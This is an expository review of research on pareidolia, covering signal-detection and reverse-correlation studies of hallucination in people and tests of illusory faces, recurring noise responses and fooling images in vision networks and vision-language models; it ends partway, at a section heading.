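Random variation in the averages falls slowly as the number of trials grows. For an observer with no internal noise who says "yes" half the time and whose template weighs 2,500 pixels equally, the expected difference at each pixel is about 0.032 standard deviations of the noise. After 20,000 trials, the random error at each pixel is about 0.014, so the pattern is visible. After 480 trials, the error is 0.091, almost three times the expected difference.

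Researchers can reduce the number of trials by using coarser noise or by making assumptions about the template. Gosselin and Schyns smoothed their images, and Roop and colleagues assumed that a few simple wave patterns can describe the template. Both methods rule out some kinds of template in advance.

The small number of trials may explain why two studies of faces disagree. *Faces in the Mist* (Rieth and colleagues, 2011) found face-like clusters, mostly near the centre, in the noise images that participants said contained a face. Salge and colleagues repeated the analysis with 480 images made of soft blobs and found no significant clusters, which they take as evidence that face-like patterns in the noise did not drive the answers. But the participants who reported the most faces described larger faces in varying places, including Einstein's and those of apes. A single average would have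 blurred these faces together even if each report had followed a real pattern in the blobs.

A classification image can also mislead researchers. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* that the calculation always produces a picture, even from random answers, and that researchers can easily trick themselves into finding a signal in it. The danger seems greatest in studies that lay the noise over a photograph of an average face, since every result will then look like a face. Researchers usually guard against this by asking other people to judge the picture, but those people can make the same mistake.

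Brinkman and colleagues propose a null control instead. They measure the size of the classification image, which is the average of the noise images a participant selected, as the square root of the sum of its squared values. They then compare this size with those from 10,000 simulated participants who answer the same trials at random. Consistent answers select similar noise images, which reinforce one another, so a real participant's average should be larger. In simulations with 1,000 trials, the method wrongly detected a signal in 4.8% of purely random participants. It correctly detected one in 97.5% of participants who answered at random on five trials in eight, but in only 56% of those who did so on three in four. A large size shows only that the answers were consistent, so someone who always chose the brighter image would easily pass the test.

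### Poorer sensitivity or a looser criterion?

Studies of people who hallucinate, or who have milder unusual experiences, have tested whether their extra false alarms come from poorer sensitivity (lower d′) or a looser criterion (lower c).

The largest differences appear in Lewy body disorders, a group that includes Parkinson's disease and a form of dementia in which visual hallucinations are common. Bowman, Bruce and colleagues (2017), in *Compensatory shifts in visual perception are associated with hallucinations*, showed 40 cluttered images to each of 55 people and hid a degraded picture, such as a teapot, in half of them. Patients who hallucinated reported objects in 63% of the empty images, against 8% for patients who did not hallucinate and 14% for healthy people of similar age. Their d′ was 0.46, while the other groups scored 2.33 and 2.37. (These figures come from trials without a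 hint. On the other trials, a related picture appeared first.)

Poor eyesight does not seem to explain the gap. The hallucinating patients had worse vision, but Bowman and colleagues found that other participants with equally poor vision still had a d′ of 2.19.

The criterion is harder to interpret because the published table and text disagree. The table gives the hallucinating patients a c of 0.28, which would make them cautious about saying "yes". But the text describes them as more willing to say "yes" than the other patients, and their hit and false-alarm rates also imply a negative c, so the table is probably missing a minus sign. Even so, their criterion did not differ reliably from that of healthy people. Each person also saw only ten empty images without a hint, so a single answer changed that person's false-alarm rate by ten percentage points.

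Bowman and colleagues suggest that the patients lower their criterion to compensate for poor sensitivity. The formula for the best criterion supports this reasoning because it divides by d′. If objects are present half the time and a miss is 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is −0.20 at a d′ of 2.37 and −1.02 at a d′ of 0.46. A loose criterion could therefore be a reasonable response to unreliable vision rather than a second fault.

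Mood can apparently change how often the same patients see faces in noise. In *Negative mood invites psychotic false perception in dementia* (2018), Watanabe, Nishio and colleagues showed 36 patients with Lewy body dementia 80 noise images, 16 of which contained faces. The patients reported an average of 24.1 false faces after a horror story and gloomy music, 11.2 with no story or music, and 9.4 after a comedy and cheerful music. When a patient said that something looked like a face, the researchers asked whether a face was actually there and counted the response only if the patient said it was, so the totals include only faces the patients believed were there.

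Watanabe and colleagues attribute the doubling of false faces to the criterion, because sensitivity did not change significantly. But by the formula they print, a higher criterion value should mean more caution, and the value was highest after the horror story, when the patients reported the most faces. This makes the explanation less clear than the doubling itself.

In schizophrenia, the results are partly the opposite. Romagnano, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia*, showed 22 male patients and 22 other men photographs of objects that resembled faces to varying degrees, upright and upside down. The patients saw faces in 51% of the upright photographs, and the other men in 63%. For upside-down photographs, the figures were 41% and 32%, which did not differ significantly. The patients had lower sensitivity (d′), 0.31 against 0.93, and the groups did not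 differ in criterion.

None of these photographs contains a face. The published values fit a calculation that counts saying "face" to an upright photograph as a hit and to an inverted one as a false alarm. If d′ was calculated this way, it measures how much a person's impression depends on the face-like arrangement being upright, and a person who experiences more pareidolia in upright objects will have a higher d′. In Bowman and colleagues' test, pareidolia lowers d′ because an illusory face counts as an error. The two studies can both be right, since this one treats an illusory face as a sign of good face detection.

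Romagnano and colleagues also measured the criterion as β, the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which equals exp(d′c). When d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 for almost any threshold, so two groups can differ in caution and still have similar values of β. These two groups probably differed little in caution, since the average response rates imply a c of about 0.10 for the patients and 0.07 for the others. One earlier study of pareidolia in schizophrenia found that patients reported more face-like patterns than healthy people, and another found that they reported fewer.

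Healthy people differ in schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild psychotic symptoms. In *You Don't See What I See*, Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016) showed 95 students 480 images of noise, half of them containing a faint face. Students who reported more unusual experiences in daily life had a looser criterion and lower sensitivity. Cropper and colleagues later found that unusual experiences correlated strongly with a looser criterion for faces among 26 students (r = −0.56), but more weakly and not significantly among 29 others (r = −0.31). The groups were small enough that both results could reflect the same underlying correlation.

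| Study | Observers | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Healthy older adults | 2.37 | c = −0.04 |
| Bowman and colleagues | Lewy body patients without hallucinations | 2.33 | c = 0.11 |
| Bowman and colleagues | Lewy body patients with hallucinations | 0.46 | c = 0.28 as printed, probably −0.28 |
| Romagnano and colleagues | Men without schizophrenia | 0.93 | β = 1.36 |
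| Romagnano and colleagues | Men with schizophrenia | 0.31 | β = 1.16 |
| Partos and colleagues | Students looking for faces | 1.2 | β = 2.0 |
| Cropper and colleagues | Students looking for faces, first experiment | 0.28 | c ≈ 0.21, averaged with a flower task |

The rows come from different tasks, so only the differences within a study are informative. Cropper and colleagues, for instance, showed their students images for 0.18 seconds, off to one side, with the faces close to invisible, so the students' results don't mean that they see worse than patients who hallucinate.

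Vivid mental imagery might also lead people to mistake an imagined face for a real one. Salge and colleagues found that people with more vivid imagery reported more faces in pure noise, but the evidence was much weaker once they removed the suggestion that half of the images contained faces. Sensitivity and criterion in the practice trials, which included real faces, had little or no relation to how many faces people later reported. Partos and colleagues, whose participants described aloud whatever they saw, found no relation between imagery and false alarms (the correlation was −0.004 for complex images such as faces and scenes).

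### Do strong expectations produce false percepts?

In one influential account, perception combines sensory evidence with the brain's expectations, and false percepts occur when the expectations outweigh the evidence. *Hallucinations and strong priors* (Corlett, Powers and colleagues, 2019) applies this account to hallucinations. A "prior" is the probability an observer assigns to something before looking.

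The simplest version is Bayes' rule:

odds of a face after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio of the evidence

Suppose a patch of static happens to contain a pattern that is 1.5 times as likely to appear when a face is present as when there is only noise. An observer who expected faces in half of the images should now put the chance of a face at 60%, while one who expected them in a tenth of the images should put it at 14%. Only the first has reason to say "face". If the pattern were 1,000 times as likely to appear with a face, both observers should be almost certain that one was present, and their expectations would hardly matter. The account therefore predicts false percepts in noise, darkness and fog, where evidence is weak.

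In some experiments, false alarms depended more on how often people expected to see a face than on how often one was present. Partos and colleagues told different groups to expect faces in 25%, 50% or 75% of the images, although the true figure was always 50%, and people who expected more faces made more false alarms. In a later experiment, Cropper and colleagues reduced the true figure to 25% while people still expected 50%, and the false alarms did not change.

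Salge and colleagues found support for the other half of the account, that the visual evidence is weak. In an experiment with continuously changing noise and occasional real faces, the people who reported the most false faces were less confident about the real ones, but not about the false ones. If their visual evidence was less reliable, expectation would have had more influence on what they saw.

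But a strong expectation and a loose criterion have the same effect on a count of "yes" and "no" answers. Someone who says "face" because the static looks like one and someone who says it because the experimenter seems to want it can produce the same d′ and c. Lhotka and colleagues note that researchers who use noise tests to study hallucination therefore look for high-confidence false alarms. Watanabe and colleagues' follow-up question serves a similar purpose.

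If strong expectations were a general trait, people prone to one kind of false percept should be prone to others. Lhotka and colleagues took 11 measures from each of 82 participants. Some came from figures that switch between two interpretations, such as the drawing that can be seen as a vase or two faces. Others came from the noise test, from photographs of clouds, trees and objects that contained hidden figures, and from questionnaires about hallucinations and delusional ideas.

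The measures showed no common factor. How long people held one interpretation of a switching figure correlated across figures (0.30 to 0.66), and the questionnaires correlated with one another (0.46 to 0.61), but the viewing times did not correlate with the questionnaire scores. Finding hidden figures in photographs correlated moderately with delusional ideas (0.36). The noise test did not correlate significantly with any other measure, including the photograph test, although psychologists call both pareidolia.

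The noise test's lack of correlation is weak evidence, because so many people scored zero on it. Lhotka and colleagues also cite a study of more than 1,000 people in which false alarms and hallucination-like experiences correlated at only 0.14. Their own study would have needed about 400 participants, nearly five times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

The separation between switching figures and pareidolia is harder to dismiss, since both kinds of measure varied considerably. Lhotka and colleagues interpret it as a sign that expectations act independently at different levels of the brain, some on simple sensory features and others on meaning. That could well be true, but a theory that allows a person to have strong expectations at one level and weak ones at another can fit almost any set of correlations unless researchers specify beforehand which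 level each test measures.

### Giving networks the noise test

Reverse correlation suits networks well because a computer can collect millions of answers in the time a person takes to give a few thousand. *White noise analysis of neural networks* (Borji and Lin, 2020) used it to reveal classifiers' templates for their labels. The method has the same limits with networks as with people. A deep network is not a linear observer, so its classification image shows its average gradient on noise, which may differ from its gradient on photographs. An ordinary classifier also has to choose a label for every image, so the result shows which noise favours one label over the others, but not which noise would make the network report something if it could decline to answer.

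Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, tested networks that don't output labels. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of small square patches and computes a long list of numbers, called features, for each patch, taking the other patches into account. "Self-supervised" means the network learned from images without human labels. Lin and colleagues concentrated on three generations of Meta's self-supervised vision transformers, DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

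Lin and colleagues fed each model white noise and examined the features from its last layer. The pixels are independent and the patches do not overlap, so neighbouring patches have nothing in common except their position. Any similarity between their features must therefore come from the network. The researchers looked for the combinations of features, or directions, that varied most from patch to patch, and displayed each one as a map of the image. The leading maps showed a weak gradient from top to bottom in DINO, patterns aligned with the grid in DINOv2, and smooth waves across the whole image in DINOv3.

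Their pareidolia index, κ, measures how much of this response recurs from one noise image to the next. The researchers take eight noise images and subtract the average over patches from each response. They then average the first four responses and the last four, multiply the two averages together entry by entry, and add up the products. Finally, they divide the sum by the average strength of a single response. If each response consists of a fixed pattern T plus a part N that depends on the particular noise, the N parts of the two halves are unrelated and their products roughly cancel, which leaves

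κ ≈ |T|² / (|T|² + |N|²)

where |T|² and |N|² are the sums of the squared entries. A κ of 1 means that the network responds identically to every noise image, and a κ of 0 means that nothing recurs.

The index was 0.20 and 0.24 for the two sizes of DINO, 0.65 to 0.78 for DINOv2, and 0.95 to 0.96 for DINOv3. Across 24 models from 11 families, the values fell into two non-overlapping groups that matched how the models were trained.

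Models with an index of 0.24 or less were trained only on an image-level objective. In DINO's version, the network receives different crops of a photograph and learns to produce matching summaries of them. Models with an index of 0.48 or more were trained on a patch-level objective, alone or alongside an image-level one. In a patch-level objective, the network learns to predict the content of hidden patches from the visible ones.

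Lin and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks that differed only in whether they had the patch-level objective. The index in the last layer was high within ten passes through the training images in the networks with the objective, and stayed much lower in the others. The index fell when they continued training a finished model without the objective. There was only one pair of each kind, but the two experiments agree with each other and with the 24 models. All the networks had strong recurring patterns in their middle layers, and the image-level models lost most of theirs towards the last layer, so the objective does not create the pattern from nothing.

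### What the recurring pattern does to photographs

The same directions dominate the features of ordinary photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3, 2% of the directions account for 65% of the variation between patches. This is a problem for methods that find objects by grouping patches with similar features, because patches may have similar features for reasons unrelated to the object.

On a standard set of photographs, one such method located an object correctly in 68.7% of images with the medium-sized DINO, but in only 47.7% with DINOv2 and 42.5% with DINOv3. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Lin and colleagues closed most of this gap without retraining. They measured the recurring directions on a single noise image and scaled each one down until it varied no more than a typical direction. A direction with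 100 times the typical variance is multiplied by 0.1. The success rates rose to 65.4% for DINOv2 and 68.1% for DINOv3. Scaling down the same number of random directions produced no such improvement.

DINOv3's features therefore contained the information about objects even before the correction. Classifiers trained on the features did equally well with and without it, presumably because they had already learned to discount the recurring directions. The pattern causes errors only when the next step weights every direction equally.

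### Is a recurring pattern pareidolia?

Lin and colleagues compare the recurring pattern to the template that a person matches against noise, but the two are almost opposites in one respect. A classification image depends on the part of an observer's response that changes with the noise, since it compares the images that drew a "yes" with those that drew a "no". The pareidolia index measures the part that stays the same. A person with an index of 1 would respond identically to every patch of static, so reverse correlation would recover nothing from them. People who see an S in only some patches of noise are matching the input to something, however loosely, whereas DINOv3 produces nearly the same waves whatever the noise is.

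The networks also do not output a category or a yes-or-no answer about whether a face is present, so they have no hits, false alarms, d′ or c. The closest equivalent is the box drawn by the object-finding method. Given 50 noise images, the method drew the same box on all 50 with DINOv3 and on 46 with DINOv2, while the boxes were scattered with DINO. But this method always draws a box, just as a classifier always picks a label, so the boxes do not show that the network detected an object.

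A simpler explanation is that the pattern encodes position. Transformers need some signal of where each patch lies, and that signal might look like gradients, grids or waves. Results from plain grey images support this. These images contain no noise to misinterpret, but Lin and colleagues could measure the unwanted directions on them too, and the correction still raised DINOv2's success rate to 66.1% and DINOv3's to 60.4%. The harm to object finding doesn't depend on the pattern's spatial arrangement. When the researchers added DINOv3's pattern to DINO's features, object finding fell to DINOv3's level, and it fell just as far when they shuffled the pattern across patches so that no waves remained.

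Position probably doesn't fully explain the results. An earlier method that removes the directions that predict a patch's position raised DINOv3's success rate only to 56.0%, well short of 68.1%. Architecture alone cannot explain the results either, because the paired networks had the same architecture and differed in their training objective. Changing DINOv2's patch size made little difference.

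Lin and colleagues suggest that the patch-level objective rewards strong expectations. A network that has to fill in hidden patches learns what patches usually contain, and because static offers no evidence, the network's response to it reveals what it learned. This resembles the account of hallucinations as strong priors. Position could be part of what the network expects, since the top of a photograph is often sky. But the experiments show only that the objective strengthens the pattern, not that the pattern represents expected content. Training the same networks on randomly rotated photographs would help to distinguish expected content from a code for position alone. If the waves reflect where sky and ground usually are, they should weaken or change, whereas a code for position alone should survive.

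Lin and colleagues also do not report the index for networks trained on labelled images or for untrained networks. Results from untrained networks would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone. Until someone measures both, "recurring response" describes the finding better than "pareidolia". An experiment closer to the human ones would attach a yes-or-no face detector to the features, set its criterion on photographs, and count how often it detects a face in static before and after the correction.

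## Do networks see faces in objects as people do?

Unlike static, an electrical outlet contains a face-like arrangement. A network that labels the outlet a face could be responding to that arrangement, as people do, or doing so for an unrelated reason. Researchers have tested for this difference in face detectors, networks trained to recognise faces and objects, and models that answer questions about images. Many of these networks detect far fewer faces than people do, and some of those that detect many still do after researchers destroy the face-like arrangement.

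### Face detectors

*Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) introduced FacesInThings, a collection of 5,000 photographs of objects in which people see faces. The researchers found the pictures by searching a huge web collection for phrases such as "accidental faces", and removed any that showed real human or animal faces. One annotator then drew a box around each illusory face and recorded how hard it was to spot, what it resembled and whether it looked accidental.

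They tested RetinaFace, a leading face detector, in two versions built on different networks (MobileNet and ResNet50). A detector proposes boxes around possible faces and gives each a confidence score. Average precision is the share of proposed boxes that are correct, averaged over confidence cut-offs ranging from strict ones that find few of the faces to loose ones that find them all. A perfect detector scores 100%. Here, a box around an illusory face counts as correct.

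| Further training on | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (as supplied) | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

A strict criterion alone can't explain the low scores, because average precision covers many cut-offs. The result looks starker at a single cut-off. Chen and colleagues ran a version of RetinaFace on 4,522 of the boxed regions, and it detected a face in 51 of them (1.1%).

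The comparison with people is lopsided, though, because a picture entered the collection only if the annotator saw a face in it. The annotator also judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental. Seeing a face on a mug that was designed with eyes and a smile is not a mistake.

Training on animal faces helped much more than blurring the training pictures or adding noise to them. Hamilton and colleagues say that it closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces, which is true for ResNet50, but for MobileNet the figure is 29%. They suggest that people see faces in objects partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals as well as other people. The experiment supports only the more modest claim that a detector trained on more varied faces accepts more illusory ones. Cartoon faces or masks might have worked just as well, but they did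 not test them.

### Which noise looks most like a face?

People don't see faces in every textured surface. To explain why, *Seeing Faces in Things* offers a simple model in which a face needs a left eye, a right eye, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region of the image. Each kind of feature appears at random, on average λ times per region. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events, a region has a λe^(−λ) chance of containing exactly one feature of a given kind and an e^(−λ) chance of containing none.

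A region fits the face if it contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three:

λe^(−λ) × (e^(−λ))³ = λe^(−4λ)

All four regions have to fit, so the chance of a face is

P = (λe^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

The logarithm of P is 4 ln λ − 16λ. Its slope, 4/λ − 16, is zero at λ = 1/4, where P peaks and about one image in 14,000 contains a face. At λ = 0.05 the images are too plain, and only one in 356,000 contains a face. At λ = 1 they are too busy. Stray features spoil nearly every face, and only one image in 8.9 million contains one. (The paper's general formula leaves out one factor of e^(−λ) per region, but its formula for four features is the one used here.)

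Hamilton and colleagues tested the prediction by asking 14 people to count the faces in noise images with nine levels of fine detail. Each person saw 90 images three times. The researchers told participants that there were no correct answers and that any face counted, human or animal. People reported the most faces at a middle level of detail, and this peak fell at nearly the same level for each person, even those who reported few faces overall. Across 5,000 noise images, the detectors with further training also found the most faces at middle levels.

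The shared peak is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem, because under the model, almost any observer that sees a face only when several features are in the right places and nothing else is in the way should have a peak somewhere. The Viola-Jones detector, a much older program that looks for simple patterns of light and dark, also has one. The peak's location could tell us more, but it depends on how much fine detail the observer can resolve. Hamilton and colleagues checked this by showing two more people the images at half the size, and found a similar peak.

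### The first quarter of a second

If people see a face in an outlet only after thinking about it, a network that processes the image in a single pass is a poor comparison. Wardle and colleagues tested how quickly the brain responds to illusory faces. They used 32 photographs of objects that appear to have faces, 32 of similar objects that don't (for example, a handbag with an illusory face was matched with one without), and 32 of human faces. Twenty-two people looked at each picture for a fifth of a second while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by the viewers' brains, which can be measured every few milliseconds.

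The recordings differed most between illusory faces and the matched objects at about 160 milliseconds, the same time as the first peak for real faces. This early timing suggests a rapid response to visual features. By about 250 milliseconds, brain activity for the illusory faces resembled that for ordinary objects. People still saw the faces after that, so the early signal seems to reflect the process that produces the impression rather than the impression itself.

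Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used these recordings to ask what kind of training makes a network respond as people do. They trained five networks with the same architecture on different tasks. Some learned to identify 1,714 people, some learned 423 object categories, and others learned a combination. None was trained on illusory faces.

Brain recordings and network activity consist of different kinds of numbers, so Gupta and Dobs compared them indirectly. For each of the 4,560 possible pairs of the 96 photographs, they measured how much the brain's responses to the two photographs differed and how much the network's did, then correlated the two sets of differences. A high correlation means that photographs that produce similar responses in the brain also tend to produce similar responses in the network.

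They applied the same method to two idealised patterns, one grouping illusory faces with real faces and the other grouping them with objects. Brain responses most resembled the first pattern at 165 milliseconds (r = 0.08) and the second at 255 milliseconds (r = 0.20). From 130 milliseconds onwards, the resemblance to the second pattern was always stronger, so even when the response to illusory faces was most face-like, it was closer to the response to objects than to real faces.

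To find which parts of a picture mattered, Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new final layer that chose between "face" and "object". They then covered one patch of the picture at a time and recorded how the choice changed. The last two columns below give the share of pixels in the eye and mouth areas of the illusory faces that counted in favour of "face".

| Training task | Peak correlation with the brain | Eyes | Mouth |
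|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people and categorise objects | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Categorise objects | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Identify people | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Only the network trained on both identities and object categories relied on the eyes, which earlier research found to be the most important feature for people. Four of the five networks relied on the mouth. Training on human identities alone produced little sign of pareidolia, which fits the finding that RetinaFace detected almost no faces in objects.

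The correlations are small, and even 0.14 corresponds to only about 2% of the variation in the brain's responses. Gupta and Dobs caution that the correlations cover all 96 pictures, so a network could score well by matching how the brain treats real faces. They had hypothesized that training on both tasks would give the best match with the brain, but adding identities to object categories did not improve the match. The case for the combined training therefore rests mostly on the evidence about the eyes, which comes from 32 pictures and one network of each kind. A second set of networks, trained from different random starting weights, would show whether 0.72 is typical.

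Gupta and Dobs also found that illusory and real faces became less similar inside the networks when they equalised basic properties of the pictures, such as brightness. Some of the similarity therefore came from those properties rather than from eyes or mouths. They also cannot rule out that feedback within the brain, which these networks lack, contributes to the human response.

### Taking the face away

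Someone who sees a face in an outlet should stop seeing it if the parts are rearranged. Chen and colleagues applied this test to six models. They gave each model boxed regions from the FacesInThings dataset to label as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. For each region, they added three controls from the same photograph in which no face should be visible: a patch of background, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a patch filled with the region's average colour.

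The vision-language models LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM answer in words. The two versions of CLIP compare an image with a short text for each category and pick the closest match. ViT-B/16 compares the image with the average of the labelled examples in each category, without using text. The table shows how often each model answered "human" for 400 illusory faces that the annotator had not read as human, for their controls, and for photographs of real faces.

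| Model | Real faces | Illusory faces | Background | Shuffled | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 93.0% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 70.6% | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | not tested | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | not tested | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

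LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL responded similarly to the illusory faces but differently to the controls. LLaVA-1.5 called all 400 real faces human and 100 of the 400 shuffled regions. After the usual correction for a perfect hit rate, its d′ is about 3.7 and its c about −1.2, so it distinguishes the two kinds of picture well but is strongly biased towards answering "human". The real faces came from another collection and were tightly cropped, so the model may have had other cues. Qwen2-VL called every real face and every single-colour patch human, which gives a d′ of exactly 0.

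Qwen2-VL can tell faces from shuffled regions, with a d′ of 2.8. But when Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 plain beige squares, it described a person every time, typically one standing in a room with a white wall. An observer that weighed the evidence would reject a plain square more easily than a shuffled outlet, because the square contains less evidence of a person. Qwen2-VL gave the same description with no image at all, so it seems to treat a blank patch as a missing picture.

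The same calculation works with the illusory faces as the signal and their shuffled versions as the noise. A high d′ then means that the answer "human" depends on the face-like arrangement. LLaVA-1.5 labeled 59% of the illusory faces human and SmolVLM labeled 5%, but their d′ values are similar, at 0.9 and about 1.0. Nearly all of the difference between them is in the criterion, which is 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.2 for SmolVLM. SmolVLM's values are rough because it labeled only one shuffled region human.

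The smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, had a d′ of −2.0 because it called shuffled regions human far more often than intact ones. It also called shuffled regions human more often than it did real faces. Heavily blurred regions had much the same effect, even though they lack the tile edges that Chen and colleagues thought might be responsible.

### Changing the question

These results came from one description of the categories, in which "human" meant "a human face" and "other" meant "none of the above". Chen and colleagues also tried the category names alone, and a version that mentioned a possible "face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. For LLaVA-1.5, real faces against shuffled regions gave these results:

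| Description of the categories | Real faces called human | Shuffled regions called human | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 99.8% | 5.8% | 4.2 | −0.6 |
| Kinds of face | 100% | 25.0% | 3.7 | −1.2 |
| Face-like patterns | 100% | 100% | 0 | −3.0 |

With the last description, LLaVA-1.5 also called every single-colour patch human. The wider definition could justify that answer for an illusory face, but not for a patch of plain colour. With names only (the first row), LLaVA-1.5 called 11% of illusory faces and 12% of single-colour patches human, so it separated real faces from shuffled regions without responding to illusory faces. Only the middle description made its answers depend on the face-like arrangement.

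Given only the category names, Qwen2-VL labelled none of the single-colour patches "human". With no image, it chose the last name in the list. When the descriptions mentioned faces, it answered "human" regardless of where that word appeared in the list.

CLIP changed in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues gave it four texts per category, with "other" now including concrete descriptions such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face". Both versions then classified intact regions as human more often than any of the three controls, and neither classified any single-colour patches as human. The original text for "other", "none of the above", doesn't describe anything an image could look like, so CLIP had assigned almost every shuffled region to one of the four kinds of face. The closed world assumption therefore applied here too, even though CLIP had an "other" option.

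Chen and colleagues conclude that several of these models treat faces as human by default. LLaVA-1.5 classified 45% of the faces labelled as animals as human. The comparison with human perception is less reliable than it sounds because the labels came from Hamilton and colleagues' single annotator, and another person might well have seen a man where the annotator saw a dog.

### Do newer models do this too?

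The six models are small or old by current standards. CLIP dates from 2021 and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, and Chen and colleagues ran all six on a laptop. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of illusory faces on current frontier models. The method needs only a model's answers, so anyone with access to those models could run it.

The nearest evidence comes from *MIRAGE* (2026), which asked models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, all the frontier models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases. So it was not only small models that described things that weren't there, at least in 2025. But a model that invents details of a missing picture might still describe a blank one correctly, as LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM did with a beige square.

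*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that the cause is training data that never include questions with a missing or mismatched image. Because the answer can often be guessed from the question alone, a model may do almost as well in training without using the image. When the image is missing, the model answers with what usually appears in images paired with such a question. That would explain why Qwen2-VL answered "human" once the question mentioned faces, though other models presumably had similar training data and did not treat blank patches this way.

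### Animals in clouds, and people who see nothing

Faces may be a special case because the brain has regions devoted to them. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) instead studied the animals people see in clouds. They cut 250 clouds out of 50 photographs of the sky and gave them to CLIP and to OneFormer, a program that finds and outlines objects. Neither found an animal in any of the clouds. This is a correct description of the sky, and is a failure only if the aim is to predict what people will see.

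Horovicz and colleagues used an image generator to alter each cloud to resemble nine animals in turn. If OneFormer could recognise the animal after only a small change to the cloud, the researchers predicted that people would see it in the original. Participants chose the predicted animals 11% of the time and the others 6% of the time. After watching a short video in which the cloud turned into the predicted animal and back, they chose it 30% of the time. The video may have helped them see the animal, or they may have inferred from it which answer the researchers expected.

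People often saw no animal in the clouds, or disagreed about what they saw. Before the videos, 54% of responses reported no animal. The best rule Horovicz and colleagues could derive from the survey answers predicted an animal whenever at least 26% of participants had seen it. Only 42% of its predictions matched what an individual participant reported, and it missed about half of the animals people saw. No model that gives everyone the same answer could do much better on these clouds.

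Agreement on illusory faces seems to be higher. For the conference poster *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images, individuals*, Villani and Maiello (2026) showed seven people 75 pictures from FacesInThings and 25 control pictures. The participants rated how face-like the pictures were, and the average correlation between participants was 0.70. They detected fewer of the faces that the original annotator had marked as hard, and took longer over them. Two versions of RetinaFace trained on illusory faces also gave the hard ones lower confidence scores.

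The seven people also differed consistently in how strongly they saw faces overall. When Villani and Maiello split the ratings in half, the halves correlated at 0.95 across participants. A detector could therefore rank the pictures much as people do and still report far more faces than one person and far fewer than another.

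## Why do networks confidently label images that nobody can recognise?

Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that a network would label with high confidence, hoping to get recognisable pictures. People had already bred recognisable pictures with similar software by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. When the researchers selected images by the network's confidence instead, most of the results were unrecognisable.

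### Breeding images for confidence

Nguyen and colleagues mainly used two networks: AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their evolutionary search keeps the best image found so far for each label. At every step, it picks one of these images at random, alters it and runs it through the network. If the altered image gets a higher confidence for any label than that label's current best image, it replaces that image. Unlike gradient ascent, the search needs only the network's outputs.

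The results depended on how the program represented an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel is a number that changes independently of the others, so the images start as static and continue to look like static. In the pattern-generating encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position. For example, a sine function of vertical position produces stripes that repeat down the image.

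LeNet gave both kinds of image a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static-like images, whose median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations. Only 45 of the 1,000 labels reached 99%, so the static lion belongs to a small minority. The patterned images reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the 86.7% that AlexNet gives to photographs it labels correctly. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which received 99.99% confidence.

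More accurate networks are not necessarily harder to fool. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, and added a simpler search. This search starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the network's confidence in the target label. After 50,000 tries, the image is still almost entirely black.

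| Network | Static-like images | Patterned images | Specks on black | Pixels changed to make the specks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 51.6% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 79.5% | 99.6% | 3.6% |

The first three columns of figures give median confidence. The searches used different numbers of tries, so the figures are useful only for comparing networks. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020 and the newest of the three, was by far the easiest to fool with static.

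Many fooling images also work on networks that were not used to make them. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, and evolved patterned images for each. The other copy gave the same label for 64% of them, when chance would be 0.1%. But both copies gave 99% confidence to the same label for only 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, gave matching labels for about a fifth. The images seem to work partly because of what networks learn in common from the same photographs, and partly because of the quirks of one network.

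### No trials without a signal

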